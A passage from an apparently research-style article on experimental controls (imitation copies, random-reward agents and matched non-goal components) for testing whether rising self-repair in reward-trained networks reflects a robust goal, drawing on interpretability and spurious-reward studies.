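These success rates are close enough that an imitation arm looks practical, at least for small networks, but the copies failed about two to three and a half times as often. When both arms succeed almost every time, their success rates can fail to show differences in how they handle difficult situations, and those differences may also matter after damage. Matching the arms on harder levels would be more informative.

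Cheng and colleagues compared the weights that connect the robot's sensors to the first layer. Averaged over 50 networks, the relative weight on each joint was nearly the same in agents and copies, with the most weight on the waist and hips. The pattern therefore did not depend on learning from reward, and Cheng and colleagues suggest it reflects the robot's body. Compensation could likewise result from the task, regardless of the training signal.

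The networks still differed in other ways. The agents' weights tended to be larger, and a network made by blending the weights of an agent and its copy could not complete the motion. If the agents' weights are also larger in later layers, agents could show more raw repair than their copies even if the repair fraction is the same.

Self-repair can't be measured in these networks as they are, because they are plain three-layer networks in which only the last hidden layer connects to the outputs. Units in the first layer have no direct effect because they act only through later units. Units in the last hidden layer have a direct effect, but no later layer could compensate for their loss. The repair fraction requires an architecture like a transformer's, in which early components can write directly to the output and later ones can respond.

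An older experiment used imitation to separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of learning it by trial and error. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) compared reinforcement learning agents with students that learned to match an expert's action probabilities. After training a network, they removed the 20 per cent of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. Ten such rounds leave about 11 per cent of the weights.

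On simple balancing and swinging tasks and on simulated walking robots, the students could lose more of their weights than the agents could before performance fell. Vischer and colleagues conclude that the agents needed more parameters because they also had to explore, cope with changing data and work out which actions had earned a reward. They left separating these factors for later work.

Their experiment measures how small a network can be and still learn the task. An ablation test measures how well a trained network performs after losing a part. The first result doesn't determine the second, because a network might need many parameters to learn the task but only a few to perform it, or it might need all of them for both.

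The result still makes exploration a plausible cause of a gap in compensation. Vischer and colleagues point out that a weight may have different roles early and late in training. Parts of the network that helped an agent explore could survive as rough alternatives to its final strategy and respond when the main components are removed. A copy that never explored would lack these parts. Exploration could also have the opposite effect, by using up capacity that a copy could devote to backups. In either case, the gap would not show that the agent's goal is more robust than the copy's.

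### Reward training and supervised tuning inside language models

In what sounds like the most relevant comparison for language models, Zhang, Hao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning makes information flow "more redundant and more flexible" (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, 2025). If redundancy here meant compensation, this would be evidence that reward training increases it. But they inferred redundancy from how importance was spread over the network, without removing any part of it.

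They examined four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. In every pair, one model had gone through supervised fine-tuning and the other was the same model after further training. Two pairs used GRPO and one used PPO for this further training, and both methods train on answers that the current model generates. The fourth pair used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two existing answers.

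Zhang and colleagues gave each model maths problems that both members of the pair solved. They then scored the connections between components by a method called edge attribution patching. For a component that writes O into the input H of a later component, the score is

score = −(gradient of the loss with respect to H) · O

This estimates how much the loss would change if the connection were removed, by extrapolating in a straight line from the intact network. One forward and backward pass gives the estimate for every connection. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer.

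The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for the first half of an average-length answer. Kurtosis is high when a few connections have extreme scores, and entropy is high when the sizes of the scores vary widely.

| Model and further training | Average size of score (×10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
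| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

The second GRPO pair was tested only on shorter excerpts because longer ones did not fit in memory. It showed the same pattern as the other two online methods. The pattern had exceptions on very short excerpts. DPO lowered kurtosis but had no consistent effect on the size of the scores, and on one dataset it lowered their entropy for longer excerpts.

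So after online reinforcement learning, more connections carried weight and fewer dominated. That may sound like redundancy, but two invented networks show why it need not be:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| How it produces a logit of 3 | Three independent components add 1 each | One component adds 3, and an idle backup adds 3 only if the first is missing |
| Attribution scores | Spread evenly over three components | All on one component |
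| Logit after removing an active component | 2 | 3 |
| Repair fraction | 0 | 1 |

Attribution scores would make network A look redundant and network B look fragile, although only B compensates. The gradient describes small changes around the intact state, so it can miss a backup that starts working only after a large change. It does include smooth downstream responses, such as those of counterweights, but it mixes them with the component's direct effect. Measuring self-repair would therefore require actual ablations in both members of each pair.

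Every reward-trained model had also received more training than its supervised counterpart, and no model received the same amount of extra supervised training as a control. DPO appears in only one model family, so the weaker effect could come from Qwen2.5 or its data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, because a model that trains on its own varied answers has to handle more situations. They report that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, gave results consistent with this.

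If they are right about sampling, a copy trained on recordings lacks both the agent's reward and experience of its own answers. On-policy distillation removes the task reward but keeps the sampling. If compensation were stronger in the agent and the on-policy copy than in the copy trained on recordings, that would suggest sampling is the cause.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the damage that supervised and reward training do to a model's existing circuits. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions with each method, then searched for the attention heads that matter in the original model and in each trained version. The original circuit had 297 heads, about half of the model's total. The supervised circuit had about 265 and the reward-trained one about 296.

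In the runs that reached the highest scores on the new task, 59.0 per cent of the original heads were still in the circuit after two rounds of supervised training, compared with 72.5 per cent after reward training. Elsewhere the paper gives the overlaps as 52 and 68 per cent. Reward training preserved more of the circuit in both sets of figures, but some overlap would occur by chance. A random selection of 265 heads would include about 46 per cent of the original circuit, and one of 296 heads about 51 per cent. The overlaps of 52 and 68 per cent are therefore 6 and 17 points above chance, and about a third of the gap between the two methods comes from the difference in circuit size.

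Supervised training also produced a cluster of heads that were each very important to the answer, while importance was more evenly spread after reward training. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured a head's necessity by how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they disrupted the head. A small fall can occur with strong self-repair or with none. If a head adds 0.5 and later layers restore 0.3 when it is disrupted, the net fall is 0.2, the same as for a head that adds 0.2 with no self-repair. The more even distribution therefore does not show that the reward-trained model compensates more.

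The design also falls short of a matched imitation arm, because the supervised model learned from fixed answers rather than from the reward-trained model, and the reward-trained model had first gone through supervised training. Rojas Nunez and colleagues compared models within bands of task score, which only partly controls for score. The top band covers everything above 65 per cent, and two models in the same band can still differ considerably. The experiment used a single model and examined only attention heads.

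Even so, the preserved circuits suggest a problem for comparisons of reward and supervised training. If the original model already compensates, the method that disturbs it less may keep more of that compensation. The reward-trained model would then compensate more than the supervised one, even though reward training added none. Measuring compensation at the starting checkpoint would reveal this by showing that it fell in the supervised model rather than rose in the reward-trained one.

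### A good copy may have the goal too

So far, the imitation arm has served as a comparison without reward, but it is harder to defend as a comparison without the goal. On a level the copy has never seen, the best way to predict a coin-seeking agent's next move may be to find the coin and plan a route to it. If the copy does this, attributing the goal to it is about as reasonable as attributing the goal to the agent. If compensation then rises equally in both, the obvious objection to using the copy as a control is that both networks hold the goal robustly.

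This objection succeeds against using the imitation arm to show that the agent lacks a robust goal or to refute goal realism, because a realist can accept that a network may acquire a goal by imitation. Equal compensation in both arms would still show that compensation follows the behaviour, or something else the arms share, and does not depend on the training signal. That would count against the claim that reward training made the goal robust, because the copy would have acquired the same compensation without reward.

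The realist can't assume that the copy has the goal either, because networks with matching outputs can differ internally. Li and colleagues compared a reward-trained model with the model it started from, looking at the directions in its internal state that least influence its logits. The 512 weakest directions contained 79.8 per cent of the internal change from reward training, measured by squared size, but accounted for only 30.0 per cent of the resulting change in the logits. A copy trained on the agent's outputs therefore gets only a weak signal to reproduce most of that change, and its earlier layers get no target of their own, so it could behave like the agent while working differently.

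Researchers could close this gap by training the copy to match the agent's internal states at every layer, an existing form of distillation. This would make the copy a worse control, because it might reproduce the mechanisms whose origin is in question. It still might not reproduce idle backups, which leave little trace in the intact network's states.

If goals supervene on behaviour, as goal reductionists such as Belrose and Pope hold, a perfect imitation arm would have the agent's goal by definition. Real copies are only known to match the agent in the situations researchers check, and may behave differently elsewhere. One way to test this is to move the coin away from the right-hand edge.

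Suppose the agent still collects the moved coin. The copy's behaviour on the same test then affects what the repair curves mean:

| | Copy also collects the moved coin | Copy goes right regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation rises equally | Reward was unnecessary for the rise, and both networks may have the goal | The rise does not identify "get the coin" as the goal |
| Compensation rises more in the agent | Something in reward training adds compensation beyond what this behaviour requires | The agent's goal may explain the gap, but so may exploration or sampling |

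The most useful result for a sceptic would be that a copy that goes right compensates as much as the agent. This would confirm in two actual networks that repair curves do not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". It would not rule out robust goals, because the copy might still hold "go right" robustly. Researchers could make a copy that goes right more likely by recording only levels with the coin at the right-hand edge, but the copy's data would then no longer match the agent's.

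Reading rising compensation as goal robustness requires a larger rise in the reward-trained agent than in the imitator, but this comparison alone cannot attribute the difference to the goal. The agent also explored, trained on its own behaviour and learned from a noisier signal. Training the imitator on-policy can remove the difference in sampling, while training another agent on an unrelated reward keeps the exploration and noise but changes what the network learns to pursue.

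## Agents trained on random objectives

An agent trained on an unrelated reward explores and learns from a noisy signal, which the imitation arm does not. But "random objective" can mean at least three things, and each gives a different control. No published study seems to have measured self-repair in agents trained in any of these ways, so the available evidence covers only other effects of such training on a network.

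### Random rewards, shuffled rewards and arbitrary goals

In the coin game, an episode is one attempt at a level. Under random reward, each episode earns 1 or 0 by chance, regardless of what the agent does. Under shuffled reward, researchers record the coin rewards from a batch of episodes and reassign them in random order. Under an arbitrary goal, the reward follows a fixed rule unrelated to the coin, such as touching a gem, so the agent can learn to earn it.

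| Control | What it shares with the coin agent | What differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | Algorithm, levels and number of updates | The agent has nothing to learn | Does the training procedure raise compensation by itself? |
| Shuffled reward | The same, plus how often rewards arrive | Rewards no longer depend on behaviour | Does the amount of reward raise compensation? |
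| Arbitrary goal | The same as random reward, plus a rule the agent can learn | Which behaviour earns the reward | Is compensation specific to the coin goal? |

An agent trained on an arbitrary objective still has a goal, so this control tests whether rising compensation is specific to the goal under study, not whether it depends on having a goal at all. Suppose compensation rises as much around the gem agent's gem-seeking components as around the coin agent's coin-seeking ones. The rise is then not specific to coin-seeking, but a defender of goal robustness could have predicted this result, since both agents may hold their goals robustly.

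An agent that never learns to collect coins has few rewards of its own to shuffle, so late in training it would receive far less reward than the coin agent. Researchers could instead give it the coin agent's rewards from the same stage of training, in scrambled order. Shuffling can also fail when the network trains on the same recorded episodes many times. If each recording keeps the same wrong reward throughout, the network can memorise which recordings are rewarded, and the shuffled reward becomes an arbitrary goal with no pattern behind it.

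### True and shuffled labels

An early experiment in image classification shows why the missing pattern matters. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) shuffled some or all of the labels on training images, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". They trained networks on true and shuffled labels until the networks gave nearly every training image its assigned label. The networks ranged from a small one for handwritten digits to a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a large photo collection.

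They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and tracked accuracy on the training images. Accuracy started near 100 per cent in every network, but it fell faster in those trained on shuffled labels. These networks were also more sensitive to random noise in their units.

Shuffling the labels changed both the objective and the amount of memorisation, so the comparison doesn't show that a real objective makes a network robust and an arbitrary one does not. A network can learn true labels from features that many images share, but it has to memorise shuffled labels image by image. Morcos and colleagues attribute the fragility to memorisation, which uses more of the network's capacity and so makes a random ablation more likely to remove something the network needs.

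They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the same correctly labelled images. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst, although all 200 had the same objective. In a network for handwritten digits, robustness began to fall when the network started to overfit, improving on the training images while getting worse on new ones. A robustness curve across checkpoints can therefore change direction while the objective stays the same.

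The gap between the two groups also depended on how many units were ablated. When training included dropout, both groups lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share that dropout had switched off. The shuffled-label networks did much worse only beyond that point. Two arms of an experiment could therefore look equally robust because the ablation was too small to separate them.

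Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy after ablation, which can stay high without any compensation. Average accuracy can also hide specific losses. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most units contributed mainly to a subset of classes, even though they mattered little more than random directions for overall accuracy. Similarly, an agent could lose its ability to collect coins on its left while its average score barely changed.

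An arbitrary goal should follow a general rule that the agent can learn. If researchers rewarded going left on a random half of the levels and right on the rest, the agent would have to memorise the levels. If it then compensated less than the coin agent, memorisation could be the reason.

### When random reward improves a model

Random reward avoids this problem because it gives the agent nothing to memorise, but it can still change a pretrained model a great deal. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Spurious Rewards*, where they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in maths, with several alternatives to the usual reward for correct answers. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

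| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The most common of the untrained model's 64 answers | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance alone | +21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

In the random condition, each response had a 50 per cent chance of reward. Chances of 0.1, 30 and 70 per cent eventually gave similar gains. With a chance of zero, nothing changed, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward.

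Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. It did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time. The paper gives the accuracy of answers without code as both 28.0 and 35.0 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the overall accuracy of 49.4 per cent. Under random reward, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6 per cent.

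Random reward brought little improvement in other model families, OLMo2 and Llama, and sometimes made the models worse. Models already trained with reinforcement learning also gained little from nearly all of the rewards.

It is not obvious how random rewards could favour a particular habit. GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

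If the rewards are random, every answer, right or wrong, has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in clipping, which limits how far an update moves a token's probability. Once the probability has risen by more than a set fraction, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. On their account, this favours whatever the model already tends to do, because likely tokens have more room to rise. With the common limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002.

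When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random reward no longer gave a reliable gain, although results varied widely between runs and some improved by chance. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their 2026 revision they attribute the gain to clipping.

### Clipping, contamination or the starting model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with the same main settings and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

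This comparison of sizes is not decisive because, under random reward, the ordinary part has no preferred direction and largely cancels out over hundreds of updates, while even a small consistent bias would add up. The improvement in unclipped runs is better evidence that clipping is not necessary for a gain.

Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit from random rewards because these rewards do them less damage. If n of 16 answers are correct, the correct answers lose an average of n(16 − n)/16 in total reward under random rewards, measured relative to the group average. The loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is exactly the total that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers, so a strong model loses less because it had less to learn. The formula may explain why training is smoother for strong models, but it does not explain why random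 rewards would improve them.

Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when the same Qwen model was tested on newly generated calculations, correct rewards produced clear gains, while random ones left performance unchanged or improved it slightly and unstably. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

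*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) applies the contamination account to the network's internals. It hypothesizes that training on uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If so, the components that matter for the task could change in an arm trained on random rewards, even though the model learned nothing from the reward.

Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also saw gains in a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training became unstable. But they write that both the original Llama model and the model that produced the reasoning show contamination on MATH-500, so this result can't settle whether contamination explains the gains.

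Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which uses newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, a later phase with more selective data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned every answer a fixed random reward. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times for each combination.

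| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Mean gain, pretraining checkpoint | Mean gain, mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Early mid-training | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

Within each row, the two checkpoints trained on the same answers and rewards, so the difference between them must come from the networks. This also limits the argument from model strength, which depends on how many correct answers receive a reward.

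In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. One mid-training checkpoint started at 20.5 per cent accuracy on real problems and reached up to 68.5 per cent when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The 68.5 per cent figure is the best of 32 runs, but it suggests that a prompt can elicit a skill that random updates then strengthen by chance.

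According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains from random reward to details of the algorithm and evaluation. Their own random-reward runs did not improve consistently. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question, since the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. For a control arm, the cause matters less than the fact that random reward can substantially change a pretrained model's behaviour.

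### Checking that a random arm is inert

A random arm is inert if training barely changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can't infer this from another model, or even from another run of the same model. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-2, Mao and colleagues found mean changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points under random reward. The largest mean increase came from eight runs that all started at 13.5 per cent, four of which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Changes can also come late. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps. Researchers therefore need to check every run at every saved checkpoint.

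One check is the distance from the starting model. For outputs, the standard measure is the KL divergence, which compares the starting model's probabilities p with the trained model's probabilities q:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

The KL divergence between the starting model's action probabilities and the trained model's is zero if the two agree. If the starting model goes left rather than right 70 per cent of the time and the trained model does so 80 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.03 nats. Researchers should calculate it on a fixed set of situations and also report how far the weights have moved, since a network can change internally without changing its outputs.

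An agent trained on random rewards may change more than the agent it is supposed to control for. In GRPO, a group of answers that all earn the same reward produces no update. A model that solves a problem 95 per cent of the time gets all 16 answers right in about 44 per cent of groups, so rewarding correct answers often produces no update. When each answer has a 50 per cent chance of a random reward, the 16 rewards are almost never identical, so the model keeps changing.

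Entropy should be checked separately because greater confidence can inflate measured repair. In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random reward lowered entropy with clipping and raised it without clipping. Their analysis of a choice between two actions shows that, without clipping, entropy falls on average if the preferred action starts with a probability below about 82 per cent and rises if it starts above that. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds effects of clipping across many model families and identifies falling entropy as the consistent driver of random-reward gains. Chen and colleagues disagree because accuracy sometimes improved while entropy rose. Whichever view is right, the random arm and the agent should use the same clipping settings, and researchers should compare their entropy before comparing their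 repair.

The task score is the most obvious check, but it depends on how researchers prompt the model. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training, by making its answers begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Training on random reward added 21.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised results, and listed *Spurious Rewards* among the discrepancies. An unchanged score is not sufficient either, because a model can switch strategy without becoming more accurate, so it helps to track known habits, such as how often the model writes code.

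An untouched copy of the starting model should go through the same measurements. Its weights never change, so its repair fraction should stay the same apart from sampling noise. If the fraction rises, the cause must be in the measurement, such as a different choice of prompts or components at each checkpoint. A run with constant reward can test the training code, since it should also leave the weights unchanged if only the reward drives the updates.

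Researchers should report all random-reward runs, including any that turn out not to be inert, because keeping only the runs that stayed close to the start would hide what the training procedure can do without a goal. In an invented example, the repair fraction is 0.30 in the untouched copy, 0.38 on average in the random arm and 0.50 in the goal-trained agent. The procedure alone then accounts for 0.08 of the difference. If the effects add up, the remaining 0.12 comes from the goal and everything else that differs, including capability. A summary of the *Spurious Rewards* paper for general readers recommends including random-reward baselines as diagnostic controls.

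### A different goal of equal difficulty

A random-objective agent that passes these checks still can't control for capability growth, because its capability has not grown. The problem is worse for an agent trained from scratch, which has no pretrained skills for random updates to strengthen. Suppose the coin agent's success rate rises from 5 to 95 per cent while the random agent's stays at 5 (invented numbers), and compensation rises only in the coin agent. Either a robust goal or greater competence and confidence would explain this. The random agent may also have no components with a consistent function, which would make its repair fraction meaningless.

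An arbitrary goal can serve as a control if it is about as hard as the goal under study. One design, which nobody seems to have tried for this purpose, puts a coin and a gem in every level, with positions drawn from the same distribution. One agent gets a reward for touching the coin and the other for touching the gem. Both must explore, recognise an object and find a route to it, so their competence should grow at a similar rate. Researchers could then compare repair at checkpoints where the two agents reach their goals equally often and have similar entropy.

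Researchers need to check how hard a random objective is to learn before they measure repair. A rule chosen at random might reward standing still, which is trivial, or something the agent never manages to do. Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers used code, so the rule was far easier to learn than getting the maths right. Training on it also improved the model's maths, so the arbitrary goal was related to the real one. In the coin game, the gem agent should collect coins only about as often as it would by running into them on its way to the gem.

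If compensation rises equally around each agent's own goal, the rise is not specific to the coin. Growing competence at any goal of this difficulty might be enough to produce it. If compensation rises more in the coin agent, the cause could still be incidental, such as the coin being easier to see. Researchers could test this by training another pair of agents with the two objects' appearances swapped. If the larger rise follows the appearance rather than the object's role in the game, the difference comes from perception.

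Neither result can separate the effects of having a goal from those of being competent, because both agents have a goal and become competent. To separate them, researchers have to compare the components within a single agent that serve its goal with components that do something else.

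## Compensation for components unrelated to the goal

Besides looking for coins, the coin-collecting agent has to recognise walls, time its jumps and avoid hazards, and some of its components mainly serve those functions. Suppose later layers compensate for the loss of a hazard-avoiding component about as well as for the loss of a coin-seeking one, and both repair fractions rise equally fast over training. The network has then become more redundant in general, and the rise is not evidence of robustness specific to the goal.

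Both sets of components belong to the same network, so they share its architecture, seed and training history, which no separate control model can fully match. They can still differ in size, depth and how often the agent uses them. Nobody seems to have made this comparison in a reward-trained agent. The closest evidence comes from language models, where researchers have looked for backups of functions that aren't goals.

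### Backups for ordinary functions

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, the source of the earlier scores for finding backup heads in GPT-2 Small, looks for heads that matter more once a chosen set of heads S is gone. For another head u, the score is

comp_u(S) = E(δz_{u|S}) − E(δz_u)

Removing u from the intact model changes the logits by δz_u, and removing u after S has been removed changes them by δz_{u|S}. E measures the size of each change as the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it. A head that is important but unconnected to S has the same effect both times, so it scores zero.

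A high score does not prove that a head makes up for the loss of S. A second quantity tests this:

repair(u | S) = m(ablate S) − m(ablate S, freeze u)

where m is performance on the task, such as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Freezing a head means holding it at its intact output so that it cannot react to the ablation. If performance falls further, the head's reaction was helping.

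In the name task, the three main name movers contributed 2.52 to a margin of 2.57, but removing them lowered the margin by only 0.28, a repair fraction of about 89 per cent for copying a name. The direct contribution of the eight known backups rose by 1.11, and that of the 133 other heads rose by 1.17 in total, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the other heads accounted for about half of the response.

Freezing the eight backups caused a drop of only 0.57, perhaps because other heads partly compensated for the freeze. Freezing eight heads picked by a gradient-based method, none of which were known backups, caused a drop of 1.36. The measure counts any helpful reaction, including a counterweight's, so a high value does not show that a head has taken over the lost function.

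The researchers then tested whether the first quantity predicts the second. They removed four groups of heads in GPT-2 Small, using three prompt templates for each group, which gives twelve test instances. They calculated the two quantities on separate prompts, ranked the remaining heads by each, and compared the rankings.

| Heads removed | What the heads do | Task | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
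| Name movers | Copy the right name into the answer | Name task | 0.204 |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name | Name task | 0.066 |
| Induction heads | Continue a pattern from earlier in the text | Repeated random tokens | 0.193 |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that a token has appeared before | Repeated random tokens | 0.030 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 instances, meaning that heads with higher growth scores tended to carry more repair. It was weak, with an average of 0.123 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.047 to 0.201. All the measurements come from one finished model, so they cannot show whether repair grew during training.

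Further evidence on induction comes from eight other models. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten heads that had high growth scores. This damaged the prediction of repeated tokens 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing the same four heads with ten random ones. In three of the models, however, removing the next ten induction heads did even more damage. Several heads clearly contribute to induction, but some may have been contributing all along rather than responding to the removal. Rushing and Nanda found anecdotal evidence that induction heads do not undergo repair.

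The evidence for backups is therefore strong for name copying, moderate for induction and very thin for duplicate-token detection. Finding out whether repair of these functions rises as fast as repair of goal components also requires measuring repair fractions at successive checkpoints.

### Finding the components that serve a goal

The growth score works only if the researcher already knows which components to remove. Earlier work had identified the name movers in detail, but it is much less clear which components would be the right ones for a goal. Results get gradually worse as mislabelled components are included. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score for finding their backups from 0.94 to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

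The most thorough attempt on a reward-trained agent is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The agent had learned to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers picked out 11 channels by eye because their activations tracked the cheese's position.

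To test their choice of 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. At squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the agent's preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect these moves mostly through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

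Mini and colleagues also edited the channels directly. Setting one activation in one channel to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too. They call the goal representation redundant for reasons like these, but they did not measure whether later layers compensate when some of the channels are missing.

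A further test compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random. The table gives the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all open squares.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese moved than when it did not. But they had more effect than the random channels even when the cheese did not move, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have selected channels with a large influence in general. The random channels would therefore be a poorly matched control for measuring repair.

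It is also doubtful whether a channel that tracks the cheese serves the goal of reaching it, because an agent trained to avoid cheese would need to know where it is just as much. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Removing the channels could simply stop the agent from seeing the cheese, and compensation for that loss would be evidence of robust perception rather than a robust goal.

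Researchers looked for something closer to a goal in a 5-million-parameter agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Probes on the agent's internal state could predict its next achievement, but probes on the raw game state did about as well. Adding the internal-state probes' directions to the agent's activations did not redirect it.

Transplanting weights was more successful. The experimenter retrained copies of the agent on single rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy. The experimenter interpreted this to mean that the agent has reflexes for particular goals, which can be partly retargeted, but no general planner that could be pointed at a new goal.

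If that is right, an agent may have many small groups of goal components instead of one. The method also identifies weights that can change what the agent pursues, but these may not be the weights that produce its current behaviour. For the coin agent, a more direct test is to move only the coin and look for components whose contribution to the agent's next move changes. Editing those components should then redirect the agent. This would still show only that the components help the agent pursue the coin, not that they contain the goal.

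### Matching the components

A matched comparison could proceed as follows. The design is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tried it.

1. Divide the test levels into three sets, for finding components, matching them and measuring repair.
2. On the first set, find goal components and possible controls by what they respond to, not by how much damage their removal does.
3. On the second set, pair each goal component with a control in the same layer that has a similar direct effect and level of activity.
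4. Ablate both members of each pair at the same dose, since a stronger ablation can produce more apparent repair.
5. On the third set, check that the direct effects still match, then measure both repair fractions.
6. Repeat the whole procedure at every checkpoint, because components can change roles.

A hazard-avoiding component has little direct effect on the choice to move towards the coin, so researchers should measure each component on the action it supports. They could use the score for moving towards the coin for a coin-seeking component, and the score for jumping when a hazard is close for a hazard-avoiding one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* similarly evaluates name movers on names and induction heads on repeated tokens.

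The measurement in step 5 should include a version with the normalisation scale frozen. When the scale was frozen in GPT-2 Small, the known backup heads kept 81 per cent of their growth scores, and the average score of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.03. So normalisation had been inflating the scores of unrelated heads as well.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides a precedent for part of this procedure. It tested whether the known backups respond to the loss of the name movers or to any damage of similar size. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the output change and average depth, then tested them on new prompts. Removing the matched sets identified the known backups with a score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, while removing the name movers scored 0.94. The known backups therefore respond specifically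 to the loss of the name movers. The matched sets may have backups of their own, which this test would not find.

Researchers comparing repair fractions shouldn't match components on damage to the task, because that damage is the total effect, which already includes any repair. Suppose two components each have a direct effect of 0.5 and each lower the logit by 0.2 when removed. Repair makes up the other 0.3 in both cases, so both repair fractions must be 0.6. Matching on both direct effect and damage would therefore remove any difference in repair fraction, which is what the experiment is meant to measure.

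The separate sets of levels protect against regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated. If only a share of the measured variation between components is real, the best estimate of a component's true value is

estimate = group average + share × (measured value − group average)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that possible controls have an average direct effect of 0.1, that half of the variation in their measured effects is noise, and that one control measures 0.5. Its true direct effect is probably about 0.3, so it is a poor match for a goal component whose true direct effect is 0.5. If researchers kept 0.5 as the control's direct effect and measured the damage on new levels, they would find a loss of 0.3 and conclude that later layers had repaired 40 per cent, even if those layers had not responded at all.

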